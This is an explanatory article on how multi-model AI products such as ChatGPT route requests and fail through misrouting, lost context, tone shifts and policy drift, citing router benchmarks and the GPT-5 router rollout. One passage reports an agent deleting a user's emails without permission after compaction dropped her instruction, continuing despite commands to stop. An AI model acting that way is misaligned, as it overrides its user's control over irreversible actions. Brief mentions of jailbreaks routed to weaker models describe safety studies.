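# How multi-model AI systems fail: misrouting, lost context, abrupt changes in behaviour, and policy drift

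## What a multi-model system is and how its failures differ from a single model's

A multi-model system is an AI product in which two or more models, or two versions of one model, handle parts of what the user experiences as one service. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive. ChatGPT is a prominent example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and "mini" versions of both that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. A router, the component that decides which model receives a request, chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this".

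Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model. Within days of its August 2025 launch, OpenAI restored an older model for some paying users and said it had fixed faulty routing.

### The path of one request

An online shop, for example, might have a support assistant that customers see as a single chat window. The assistant combines a small, cheap model for routine questions, a large model for difficult ones, a fallback model that answers when a safety check stops the large one, and a refund tool (software that a model can call to send money back). The shop has a rule that the assistant never refunds more than 100 dollars. Engineers call this kind of rule an invariant, meaning a condition that must stay true through every step of a task.

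A customer writes that her $140 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. She wants a refund and asks the shop not to send anything to her old address.

Her message first reaches a gateway, the software between the shop's application and the companies that run the models. The gateway routes requests, spreads the load and enforces rate limits. If one provider is down or overloaded, the gateway can send the message to another, which engineers call failover. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues the faults that occur in gateways.

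The router then selects from the model pool, the set of models available to it. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish two ways of selecting. A router in the strict sense picks one model based on the request, before any model responds. A cascade tries a small model first and passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks inadequate. Production systems often combine the two. In this example, the router picks the large model because the request is a complaint about damage and money.

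The large model keeps no memory between calls. It works only from the text that the application sends each time, usually the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. To issue a refund, it writes a structured call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The tool executes the call and returns the result to the conversation as text.

The large model may also delegate, for example by having the small model read the warranty and report whether a cracked tank qualifies. The small model then starts from the prompt that the large one writes for it, so the delegation rules printed in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, require every such prompt to be self-contained. Some rules are hard to pass down. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a delegated model that receives only a tool's signature, meaning the tool's name and the inputs it accepts.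 That model cannot check a rule that depends on the client's risk profile, because its text doesn't include the profile. In the shop, a model that sees only an order number and an amount cannot check whether the customer has already had 80 dollars back.

The system also has a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or outputs and can stop the large model before it starts answering or partway through. Suppose the customer adds that descaling acid leaked out and asks how dangerous the fumes are. The classifier may misclassify this as a request about chemical weapons and stop the large model.

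The system can then re-run the request on the fallback model. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes one version of this. The refusal comes back as a normal response with a success code, and if the developer has switched fallback on, the same request runs again on another model. The final response names the model that answered. Only a classifier's decline triggers the re-run. An overload or a rate limit goes back to the developer as an error, so fallback and failover are separate mechanisms even when both end in a different model. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation usually go straight to the fallback model. This is a form of session pinning, or sticky routing, which keeps a conversation on the model that last served it.

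The customer gets one reply, but as many as four models may have written or judged part of it. A handoff occurs whenever one model continues work that another began. What the next model receives depends on the system's design. In *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of one-time handoffs, it receives every file that the previous model changed, and it gets the earlier conversation either directly in its context or as a log file.

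### Why companies combine models

Cost is the usual reason for using several models. Requests vary widely in difficulty, and a shop that sends "where is my parcel?" to its most powerful model pays for ability it does not use. Moslem and Kelleher also conclude that good routing can outperform even the best single model, because models have different strengths. It is less clear how often routers achieve this. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) examined six commercial routers and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

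Speed is another reason to combine models. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model immediately writes the opening words of a reply and a far larger cloud model continues it, possibly mid-sentence. Without instructions to the contrary, the large model treats the opening as a finished remark and responds to it. The designers therefore instruct it to complete the fragment first, and allow it one corrective sentence if the small model started in the wrong direction.

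A second provider also keeps the service running when the first one fails, but only if it can handle the traffic. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a companion project to Pandey and Singh's catalogue, warns that retries that are harmless at a large primary provider can overload a backup with a tight rate limit. Both works come from people who have their own gateway and therefore a stake in the problem, but the warning follows from simple arithmetic about traffic.

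The newest reason to combine models is to give more people access to a powerful one. In June 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public, although it considered the model's hacking and biology skills dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers deliberately pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this affected under 5 percent of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. Two months earlier it had released a model of the same class only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure firms. The second model thus helped make a general release acceptable to Anthropic.

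Companies also have commercial reasons to use several models. Goldman quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, on the savings from continuing to use older models, and Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, on the convenience of upgrading one part at a time. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it planned to merge GPT-5's parts into a single model, but Nishihara expected routing to stay.

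### Four classes of failure

| Class | Definition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | A request goes to a model other than the one the system's own goals call for | The small model gets the complaint about the cracked tank and misreads the warranty |
| Context shearing | History, reasoning or constraints disappear at a boundary between models or tools | The fallback model never receives the request about the old address |
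| Behaviour discontinuity | Quality, tone or format changes abruptly because the model changed | A patient, detailed conversation turns curt halfway through |
| Policy drift | The system comes to apply its rules differently although the written rules stay the same | After an upgrade the assistant accepts late returns that it refused in spring |

Misrouting is judged against the system's own goals. If the shop wants a weaker model to handle hazardous chemistry, sending it a question about acid fumes is misrouting only when the question isn't hazardous, as when the classifier misjudges a worried customer. Sending an easy question to the large model is also misrouting if the shop's goal is to save money, even though the customer gets an excellent answer.

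"Router", "cascade" and "failover" are established terms, and "misrouting" is clear to anyone who knows them. "Context shearing" has no settled use in the research literature and is only a description, as is "behaviour discontinuity". The closest match to shearing among the fifteen kinds of failure in Vinay's *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) is "loss of context and truncation". Researchers who work on long-running agents use the term "context compaction" when software replaces a long history with a summary, which is a common way for constraints to be lost. The closest established label for policy drift is "version drift", but it covers only changes that come from a new version of a model. Pandey and Singh include a category for silent drift across versions in their catalogue, but they found no case documented to their standard.

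One event can belong to several classes of failure. For example, when a fallback model takes over mid-conversation, it may lack part of the history and write in a different tone.

Misrouting, context shearing and behaviour discontinuity can all happen within an afternoon, without any change to the system. The small model and the large model differ, and the customer notices the difference when her conversation moves between them. Policy drift is a change over time. An engineer can expose differences between models by sending the same request to every model in the pool on the same day. To detect change over time, she can send the same request along the same route some weeks apart. Both comparisons need repeated runs because, as Vinay notes, one model can give quite different answers to an identical prompt.

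A router can blur the distinction. OpenAI trains GPT-5's router continuously on live signals, including when users switch models manually. The share of requests sent to each model can therefore change even if the models don't. If the shop's router worked this way, customers might find the assistant stricter in June than in March because the router was sending more of them to a model that was already stricter in March.

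### A test for what is peculiar to these systems

Many complaints about an AI assistant have nothing to do with how many models it uses. You can usually tell whether a failure comes from using several models by asking if it would disappear if one fixed model handled everything with access to the full history.

A system with one model can't misroute a request, but it may well give the same bad answer. A shop that ran everything on its small model, for example, would misread many more warranties than it would with routing. Misrouting is peculiar to multi-model systems because a suitable model was available and the request went to a different one.

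Language models produce fluent falsehoods even when the prompt is correct. For example, the assistant might tell the customer that her machine has a five-year guarantee when no such guarantee exists. Vinay therefore places these errors among the failures internal to a model. Extra models can make the damage worse, because the next model receives the invented guarantee as ordinary text, with nothing to mark it as false.

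A failure is harder to classify when a rule disappears because software has summarised a long history, a process called compaction. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison reproduced on his weblog, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent then tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop.

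Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the constraint. Restating the constraint right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the omission explains much of the harm but not all of it. Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17 percent of user constraints.

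The test changes two things at once: the number of models and the completeness of the history. A single model with the full history avoids this failure because it doesn't rely on a summary, but that doesn't show that using several models caused the failure. Wang and colleagues separated the two changes in one setting, where the same model produced the history and then summarised it. Only 8.4 percent of the constraints survived, so the loss came from the summary and can happen with just one model. A single-model product can't always avoid summarising by keeping the full history, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once.

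Using several models makes the loss more likely because each handover is another chance for it to happen. Handing over is nearly the same operation as summarising. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training a single agent, calls for "a handoff summary for another agent". In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated summarising by giving agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary had lost a third of what remained, less than 2 percent would have been left after ten. The models differed widely in how much they dropped, which could explain why the measured loss was smaller. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone went missing around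 six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The shop's refund limit and the customer's wish about her old address are both the kind of instruction that went missing more often.

Passing the whole conversation to the new model helps, but it does not make a handoff harmless. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models take over unfinished work from another model. All six met every requirement of a task more often with the full history than with only recent messages; for GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 44.7 to 57.9 percent. The researchers chose tasks that depended on earlier events, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday conversations. Even with the full history, the best of the six failed to meet every requirement in more than 40 percent of tasks, though some of those failures may have little to do with the change of model.

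## Why routers pick the wrong model

When the message about the cracked tank arrives, the shop's router must estimate from the text alone whether the small model would read the warranty correctly. Outages and safety checks can also divert a request, but routers make many poor choices even when every model in the pool is available. The estimate may be wrong, or the rule that uses a correct estimate may still lead to a choice the operator would not have wanted.

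### The routing rule

Developers usually train a router on past results. They put the same questions to every model in the pool and record which answers were right and what each one cost. From this record the router learns to predict two quantities for a new question and a given model: q, the probability of a correct answer, and c, the cost of producing it. It then picks the model with the largest value of

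q − λc

where λ (lambda) is the amount of accuracy the operator will give up to save one unit of money. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, write the rule in this form.

Suppose the shop's router estimates that the small model has a 70 percent chance of answering the warranty question correctly for 0.1 cents, and the large model a 90 percent chance for 2 cents. If the shop values a cent at 5 percentage points of accuracy, λ is 0.05. The small model then scores 0.70 − 0.005 = 0.695 and the large model scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the router picks the large model. If the shop values a cent at 20 percentage points, the scores become 0.68 and 0.50, and the router picks the small model. When the predictions are accurate, no other rule achieves higher average accuracy for the same average spending.

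Many routers start making these predictions by converting the question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The simplest method, nearest neighbours, finds perhaps 100 past questions with the most similar vectors and averages each model's performance on them.

When routing by topic, the developer sorts past questions into groups and assigns each group to the model that did best on it for the price, rather than making a prediction for each question. Moslem and Kelleher point out that the developer can add a new model without retraining, after testing it on the existing groups. The drawback is that the easiest and hardest questions on a topic, such as warranties, go to the same model.

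A cascade checks one model's answer before deciding whether to try another. FrugalGPT, an early example in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, tries models in a fixed order. A small scoring model rates the reliability of each answer, and the system returns the first one that clears a threshold. Every failed attempt adds to the bill and to the customer's wait, and the result depends on how well the system can judge an answer. Asking a model how confident it is works poorly in the experiments they review. For programming questions, running the code against tests is a better check.

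### Six commercial routers against a random choice

A router is worth having only if it does better than a choice made without reading the question. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* tests this by comparing routers with a baseline that sends a fixed share of questions, picked at random, to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Changing the share changes the average cost, so the baseline can match the spending of almost any router. For example, a router that spends 60 dollars per thousand questions is compared with the random mix that costs the same. The two models were Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 set to high reasoning effort.

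In late August 2026 the researchers sent 800 questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings. The questions were divided equally among eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. They recorded which model each router chose, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves to measure every cost and score the same way. They also graded 26 models on the questions to measure each question's difficulty.

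| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct answers | Gap to random choice at equal cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 |
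| OpenRouter auto-beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Microsoft Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
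| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

No setting beat the random choice, and 13 of the 14 fell short by more than the margin of error. A random mix costing only 10 dollars per thousand questions got 81.2 percent right, slightly more than any router did at any price. The one setting within the margin of error was for vLLM's router, which had an advantage because the researchers gave it all their training data and the eight categories of their own test. That router sorts questions into categories that its user defines.

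Part of the gap comes from the choice of models the routers were compared against. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for less than two weeks, and some of the routers could not yet call it. When the random pair was limited to models that each router could call, five settings came within the margin of error, but the other nine still lost to the random pair.

All six researchers work at Fastino Labs and present their own router in the same paper, so they have some interest in how competing routers score. Their router also did no better than random choice, which makes the result more believable. The test was narrower than the products' normal use, with English benchmark questions, each sent as a single message, and one answer per model. OpenRouter's router follows what the company's users have recently chosen for similar tasks and doesn't predict quality, while vLLM's has no mechanism for saving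 money. The table therefore compares products a customer can buy, and is weaker evidence of how well the q − λc rule works when applied carefully.

### Why the hardest questions stay with the weak model

The researchers found four patterns in the routers' choices. They call the first "difficulty blindness" and measured it with a statistic called gamma, which is +1 if harder questions always go to stronger models, 0 if difficulty and model strength are unrelated, and −1 if harder questions always go to weaker models. No commercial router scored above +0.20.

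That looks like poor engineering, but a router that follows the rule perfectly would also neglect the hardest questions. The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, shows why. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty d, and puts the probability of a correct answer at

σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Take a strong model with ability 2 and a weak one with ability 0.

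| Difficulty of the question | Strong model is right | Weak model is right | Gain from using the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The gain is largest halfway between the two abilities. It shrinks on either side because the weak model usually answers easy questions correctly and both models usually fail on very hard ones. The rule sends a question to the strong model only when the gain exceeds λ times the extra cost. If the operator needs a gain of more than 20 points to justify that cost, the question of difficulty 1 goes to the strong model, while the question of difficulty 4 goes to the weak model, which has a 98% chance of getting it wrong.

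The graded answers followed the same curve. When the researchers moved one fifth of the questions from a cheap model to an expensive one, overall accuracy was 6.3 points higher if they chose questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than if they chose the hardest fifth.

Whether this counts as misrouting depends on what the operator wants. The researchers think users would prefer the stronger model to attempt a question even if it will probably fail, and would choose it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They acknowledge that this is a judgement and treat the correction based on it as optional. By contrast, Moslem and Kelleher describe a method called Firewall Routing, which holds back questions no model in the pool can answer because escalating them only wastes money. The scoring also ignores how close a wrong answer is to being right, so a strong model's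 nearly correct attempt earns no more than nonsense from a weak one.

### Short answers, familiar topics and crowded pools

The second pattern, length reversal, comes from the cost term. Questions that need long answers tend to be harder, so a router that responded to difficulty would send more of them to strong models. In five of the 14 settings, routers did the opposite. For example, suppose the strong model adds 30 points on each of two questions, but costs an extra cent on the one with a short answer and an extra ten cents on the one with a long answer. If λ is 0.05 for each cent, the extra costs weigh 5 and 50 points, so only the short question goes to the strong model. This can make a router look very efficient. In the study, sending the expensive model the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than sending it the hardest fifth, for 1.5 percent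 of the cost. The researchers call this "accuracy hacking".

In the third pattern, called semantic matching, a router sends nearly everything from one source to one model, however easy or hard the individual question is. A question's source is much easier to recognise than its difficulty, and recognising the source is enough to score well on a test whose benchmarks differ in difficulty. This approach fails when the training data are unrepresentative. For example, a router trained only on hard mathematics learns to send all mathematics to an expensive model, including sums that any model can do.

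Torti and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the vectors. They examined RouterBench, a widely used collection of about 35,000 questions with recorded answers from 11 models, and looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each question. On average, 95.5 percent of them came from the same original benchmark as the question. The vectors do carry some information about difficulty, but the signal was weak on RouterBench. Any router that relies on such vectors will therefore identify a question's topic more easily than its difficulty.

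The last pattern is a poorly chosen pool of models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less, so there was little reason to use most of the other models. Even when every question's difficulty was known perfectly, a router gained at most one point from having more than two models to choose from. Yet Orca's router spread the 800 questions over 96 models. Nadir's pool was too narrow, because it offered only Claude models and the cheaper ones were poor value.

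Large pools make sense if models have different specialities. To test this, the researchers extended the Rasch model so that each model could be better or worse at particular kinds of question, but this barely improved the predictions. They conclude that when a commercial router does worse than a random choice, the pool is the more likely cause. On SPROUT, however, an older collection with more varied models, routing by source beat routing by difficulty, so specialisation may matter more in some pools than in theirs.

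### A ceiling that better training barely moves

Routers from the research literature also pick the wrong model, so the problem does not appear to be limited to commercial products. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 research methods under identical conditions on five benchmarks. It compared them with an oracle, an imaginary router that sees all the graded answers first and picks a model that got the question right whenever there is one. The best configurations fell between 10.6 and 29.4 points short of the oracle.

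The methods also had nearly the same scores. The top five differed by 0.22 points on average, and nearest neighbours, the simplest approach, was among the leaders on every benchmark. Leading routers could pick different models for as many as 70 percent of questions and still score within about half a point of each other, because each answered correctly about as many questions that the other missed.

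Most of the shortfall came from hard questions, which Lu and colleagues define as those that only a few models in the pool get right. These questions made up 9 to 43 percent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the shortfall. The routers sent them to much the same models as other questions, strongly favouring whichever model was best overall, even though the models that got them right were spread across the pool. Lu and colleagues infer that routers learn how good each model is in general but very little about which model will get a particular question right.

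The team increased the training data from 23,000 to about 302,000 questions, used a larger model to read them, and trained all parts of the router together. These changes raised accuracy across eight methods by an average of only 1.24 points, leaving the methods about 13 points below the oracle.

Comparing a router with an oracle is unfair because the oracle gets credit for every lucky guess by any model. Lu and colleagues checked how much of the gap between routers and the oracle was luck by collecting ten answers per question and counting a model as correct only if most of its answers were correct. About 93 percent of the gap remained.

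This is consistent with the Fastino finding that a well-chosen pool leaves a router almost nothing to gain, because the two studies use different ideals. The perfect router in the Fastino study chooses a model based on how hard each question is, whereas the oracle chooses based on which model will answer it correctly. The two differ on questions that a generally weaker model answers correctly and a stronger one does not. There are many such questions, at least in the pools that Lu and colleagues used, but none of their 21 methods could identify them well from the question alone. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router the beginning of a model's attempt, which would make it more like a cascade.

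### Routing collapse: paying more for the same answer

A preference for whichever model is best overall also costs money. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied routers that pick the model with the highest predicted score within a spending limit for each question. As they raised the limit on RouterBench, several routers ended up sending almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model in the pool. Lai and Ye called this "routing collapse" in an earlier version of the paper. An oracle that took the cheapest of the equally good answers used GPT-4 for fewer than 20 percent of questions.

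The current version shows that near-ties between models' predicted scores are only part of the explanation. In the earlier account, as Moslem and Kelleher summarise it, predicted scores are often nearly equal, so small prediction errors decide the winner and increasingly favour the strongest model as the limit rises. But random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one, and when the researchers added purely random noise to the scores, the expensive model won about 50 percent of the time. When they also gave each model a small bonus in line with its general ability, the expensive one won 68 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought the figure back to about 50 percent.

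They then looked for such a bonus in trained routers by splitting each model's score into its average over all questions and the part that varied with the question. For three common types of router, the average alone favoured the expensive model in more than 92 percent of comparisons between equally good answers. The part that varied with the question showed no such preference. A higher spending limit exposes this bias because price no longer influences the choice once the expensive model is affordable.

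How much money this wastes depends on how often a cheaper answer would have been just as good. That was true of about 95 percent of questions on RouterBench but only 14 percent on MixInstruct, which grades answers on a continuous scale and so has few exact ties. Removing the average from the scores does not solve the problem, because the router also uses that average to pick the better model when the difference matters. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router, EquiRouter, to rank the better answer first and to prefer the cheaper model when two answers are equally good. It matched the strongest single model on four benchmarks at 78 to 95 percent of that model's cost. Of seven existing routers they tested on RouterBench, only two matched GPT-4, and those cut costs by less than 3 percent.

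### Questions unlike the training data

When a shop starts selling garden furniture, it will get questions unlike any its router was trained on. Torti and colleagues simulated this by removing one benchmark at a time from the training data and then testing the router on it. They scored each router by its accuracy minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels. A nearest-neighbour router did slightly worse than always using the best single model, scoring 0.6615 against 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT, so it gave no benefit on unfamiliar questions.

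When a router's data doesn't include a question's own benchmark, the question's nearest neighbours in that data are misleading. On RouterBench, an average of 78 percent of them came from a single other benchmark that resembled the question in subject or format. That benchmark was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model would do well.

The researchers partly fixed this by replacing the usual vectors with the internal state of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. With no other change, the nearest-neighbour router's score rose to 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT. The new vectors more often matched a question with others that needed the same form of answer, though this did not explain all of the improvement.

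Moslem and Kelleher found that few of the methods in their survey had been tested on unfamiliar questions, which they call a gap in how researchers evaluate routers. Published accuracy figures therefore mostly measure performance on familiar questions. A router can also become outdated when the models in its pool change, even if the questions stay the same.

### Two kinds of error with unequal costs

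A router can err by sending an easy question to the large model, which wastes a cent or two, or by sending a hard question to the small model, which may give the customer a wrong answer. Moslem and Kelleher observe that most routers combine both errors into a single score, which cannot distinguish a choice that wastes money from one that harms the customer.

The rule also treats all wrong answers alike. If the router's choice leads to a mistake about where a parcel is, the shop has to send a second message, while a mistake about the warranty on a 140-dollar machine can cost it the price of the machine. Both lower q by the same amount. An operator who wants the router to be more careful with refunds has to give those questions more weight or set a lower threshold for calling the large model. The operator can also have the small model's answers checked before they go out. CRE-Router, which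 Moslem co-developed, first chooses a model by topic, then checks the answer only if it came from a cheaper model, so the check adds no cost when a strong model has answered.

Sending a query to a cheaper model than it needs can also affect safety. The survey describes a benchmark on which routers trained on human preferences sent some jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to weaker, less safe models while sending simple questions to the strongest one. People can also craft input to steer routers.

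A router designed to save money may unintentionally give worse service to people who write in less common languages or unusual styles. This would happen if the questions that small models handle worst came disproportionately from those people. Moslem and Kelleher raise this risk but do not measure it. The Fastino test cannot settle the matter because all its questions were in English.

A provider and its users may also disagree about which choice is an error. Moslem and Kelleher cite a mathematical analysis by Mahmood (2025) of a provider whose users can retry or give up. If the cheapest model for the provider isn't the best one for the user, the provider's most profitable routing policy differs from the one users would choose, so a request can reach the model the provider intended and still get a poor result for the user.

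### Where routing pays

RouteLLM provides the most convincing result in favour of routing, because it passed the kind of test the commercial routers failed. It chooses between a strong model, GPT-4, and a weak one, Mixtral 8x7B. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat, it recovered half of the quality difference between them by sending 13.4 percent of questions to GPT-4. Random routing needed to send 49 percent to do the same. RouteLLM predicts whether the strong model's answer will be better than the weak one's, so it directly estimates the gain from using the strong model, which is what matters in the Rasch example.

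MixLLM, another router in the survey by Moslem and Kelleher, reached 97 percent of GPT-4's quality at 24 percent of its cost. When Lai and colleagues required existing routers to match GPT-4 fully, they measured savings of less than 3 percent. Much of the saving therefore seems to depend on accepting a small loss of quality.

These figures come from the routers' own developers and mostly involve older models. They are also hard to compare, as Moslem and Kelleher stress, because the developers used different measures and different pools of models even when they shared a benchmark. More recent support comes from Torti and colleagues, whose best simple router scored 0.716 on RouterBench questions from benchmarks missing from its training data, against 0.662 for the best single model. But the recorded answers in RouterBench also come from older models, whose abilities and prices differ widely.

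The case for routing is weaker with current models. When a cheap model is nearly as good as the best one, a company can get most of the saving by using the cheap model for everything. Routing can also fail when the models differ widely in ability. When the Fastino researchers replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with a much weaker model, even a router given the true difficulty of each question did worse than a random choice at the same cost, because the hardest questions also needed the longest and most expensive answers. That router did better than random at most budgets once the researchers charged a fixed price per model and scored only the easier questions, so a router's measured value depends partly on how its evaluators count costs.

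### What users and logs show

Customers usually cannot see which model answered, so a misrouted request looks to them like any other bad answer. They may send the same question again or, if the product allows it, switch models by hand. One method in Moslem and Kelleher's survey treats such retries as a sign of dissatisfaction and trains a router on them, and OpenAI uses manual switches to train the GPT-5 router. Neither signal reliably identifies misrouting, since people also retry when the right model has given a poor answer. Choosing a needlessly expensive model produces no complaints and shows up only on the bill.

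Logs are more useful if they record the chosen model, topic, answer length and cost of each request. A router that matches topics will send nearly all questions on one subject to one model. Length reversal shows up as an expensive model producing mostly short answers. To find routing collapse, an engineer can raise the spending limit and check whether the most expensive model's share of requests climbs towards 100 percent while answer quality stays the same.

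Difficulty blindness is harder to detect because ordinary logs do not record how hard a question was. The engineer has to take a sample of real questions, run them through every model in the pool and grade the answers. If the router sends questions that most models get wrong to the same mix of models as other questions, it is not responding to difficulty. She can also use the graded sample to compare the router with a random choice between two good models at equal cost.

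## Requests sent to the wrong model by outages and load balancing

Even if the shop's router judges the complaint about the cracked tank correctly, the small model may still answer it because the component that switches between models is down or the load balancer is misconfigured. OpenAI and Anthropic each had a fault of this kind in August 2025.

### The failed autoswitcher at GPT-5's launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The name covered six variants, which OpenAI matched with older models in the system card.

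| Variant | Older model it succeeded | Use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Most questions in ChatGPT |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Harder questions |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Replaces main after a usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Replaces thinking after a usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | The thinking model with extra parallel computation, on higher plans |
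| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Developers only |

Until then, users had picked a model from a menu. Goldman reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "very confusing mess". The launch made many of them dependent on the router. Willison noted that old conversations with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, would now open in GPT-5, where the router decided whether a question got any reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), paying users could still select the reasoning model. The company trained the router on when users switched models manually, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

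Altman wrote on 8 August that GPT-5's "autoswitcher", which chooses between its fast and reasoning models, had been out of commission for "a chunk of the day" the previous day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). On Reddit he called the outage a "sev", which TechRadar's *'We hear you'* explains as a system issue. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* adds that some questions had not reached the reasoning model, so the fast model presumably answered them.

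Altman announced that OpenAI would adjust the decision boundary, which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. OpenAI would also show more clearly which model was answering and make reasoning easier to turn on manually. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post that Willison (2025) also reproduced that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

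OpenAI repaired the switch and moved the boundary at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much harm the outage did. The repair restored the policy OpenAI had chosen, but moving the boundary changed that policy, which suggests that OpenAI was also unhappy with some of the router's choices when it worked. In his statement, Altman did not say how long the outage lasted or how many questions it affected.

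The bad answers that people posted don't show whether an outage caused them. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer when asked whether 8.888 repeating equals 9, and failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. Either error could have come from a broken switch, a working router that rated the question as too easy, or a reasoning model that made a mistake. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that the real problem was that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their contradictory answers, but he could not confirm it. An outage is also a convenient explanation for a company whose new model has disappointed people, though Altman's account is specific and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a breakdown on launch day.

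### From automatic routing to a slider

OpenAI kept the router in its next release, with GPT-5.1 Auto continuing to choose a model for each question, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (November 2025). In a release note of 11 December, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI said it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap paid plan. GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, now answered them by default.

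The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by Wired. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched. Gizmodo attributed the withdrawal to cost. The Decoder stressed users' impatience, saying that people have learned to expect that faster software is better and that a reasoning model makes them wait. Both explanations are plausible, and neither implies that the router was sending questions to the wrong models, since sending more questions to a slow and expensive model raises costs and waiting times even when the routing is correct.

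Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but OpenAI gradually made it less visible. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 it became an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a configuration menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that the company retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

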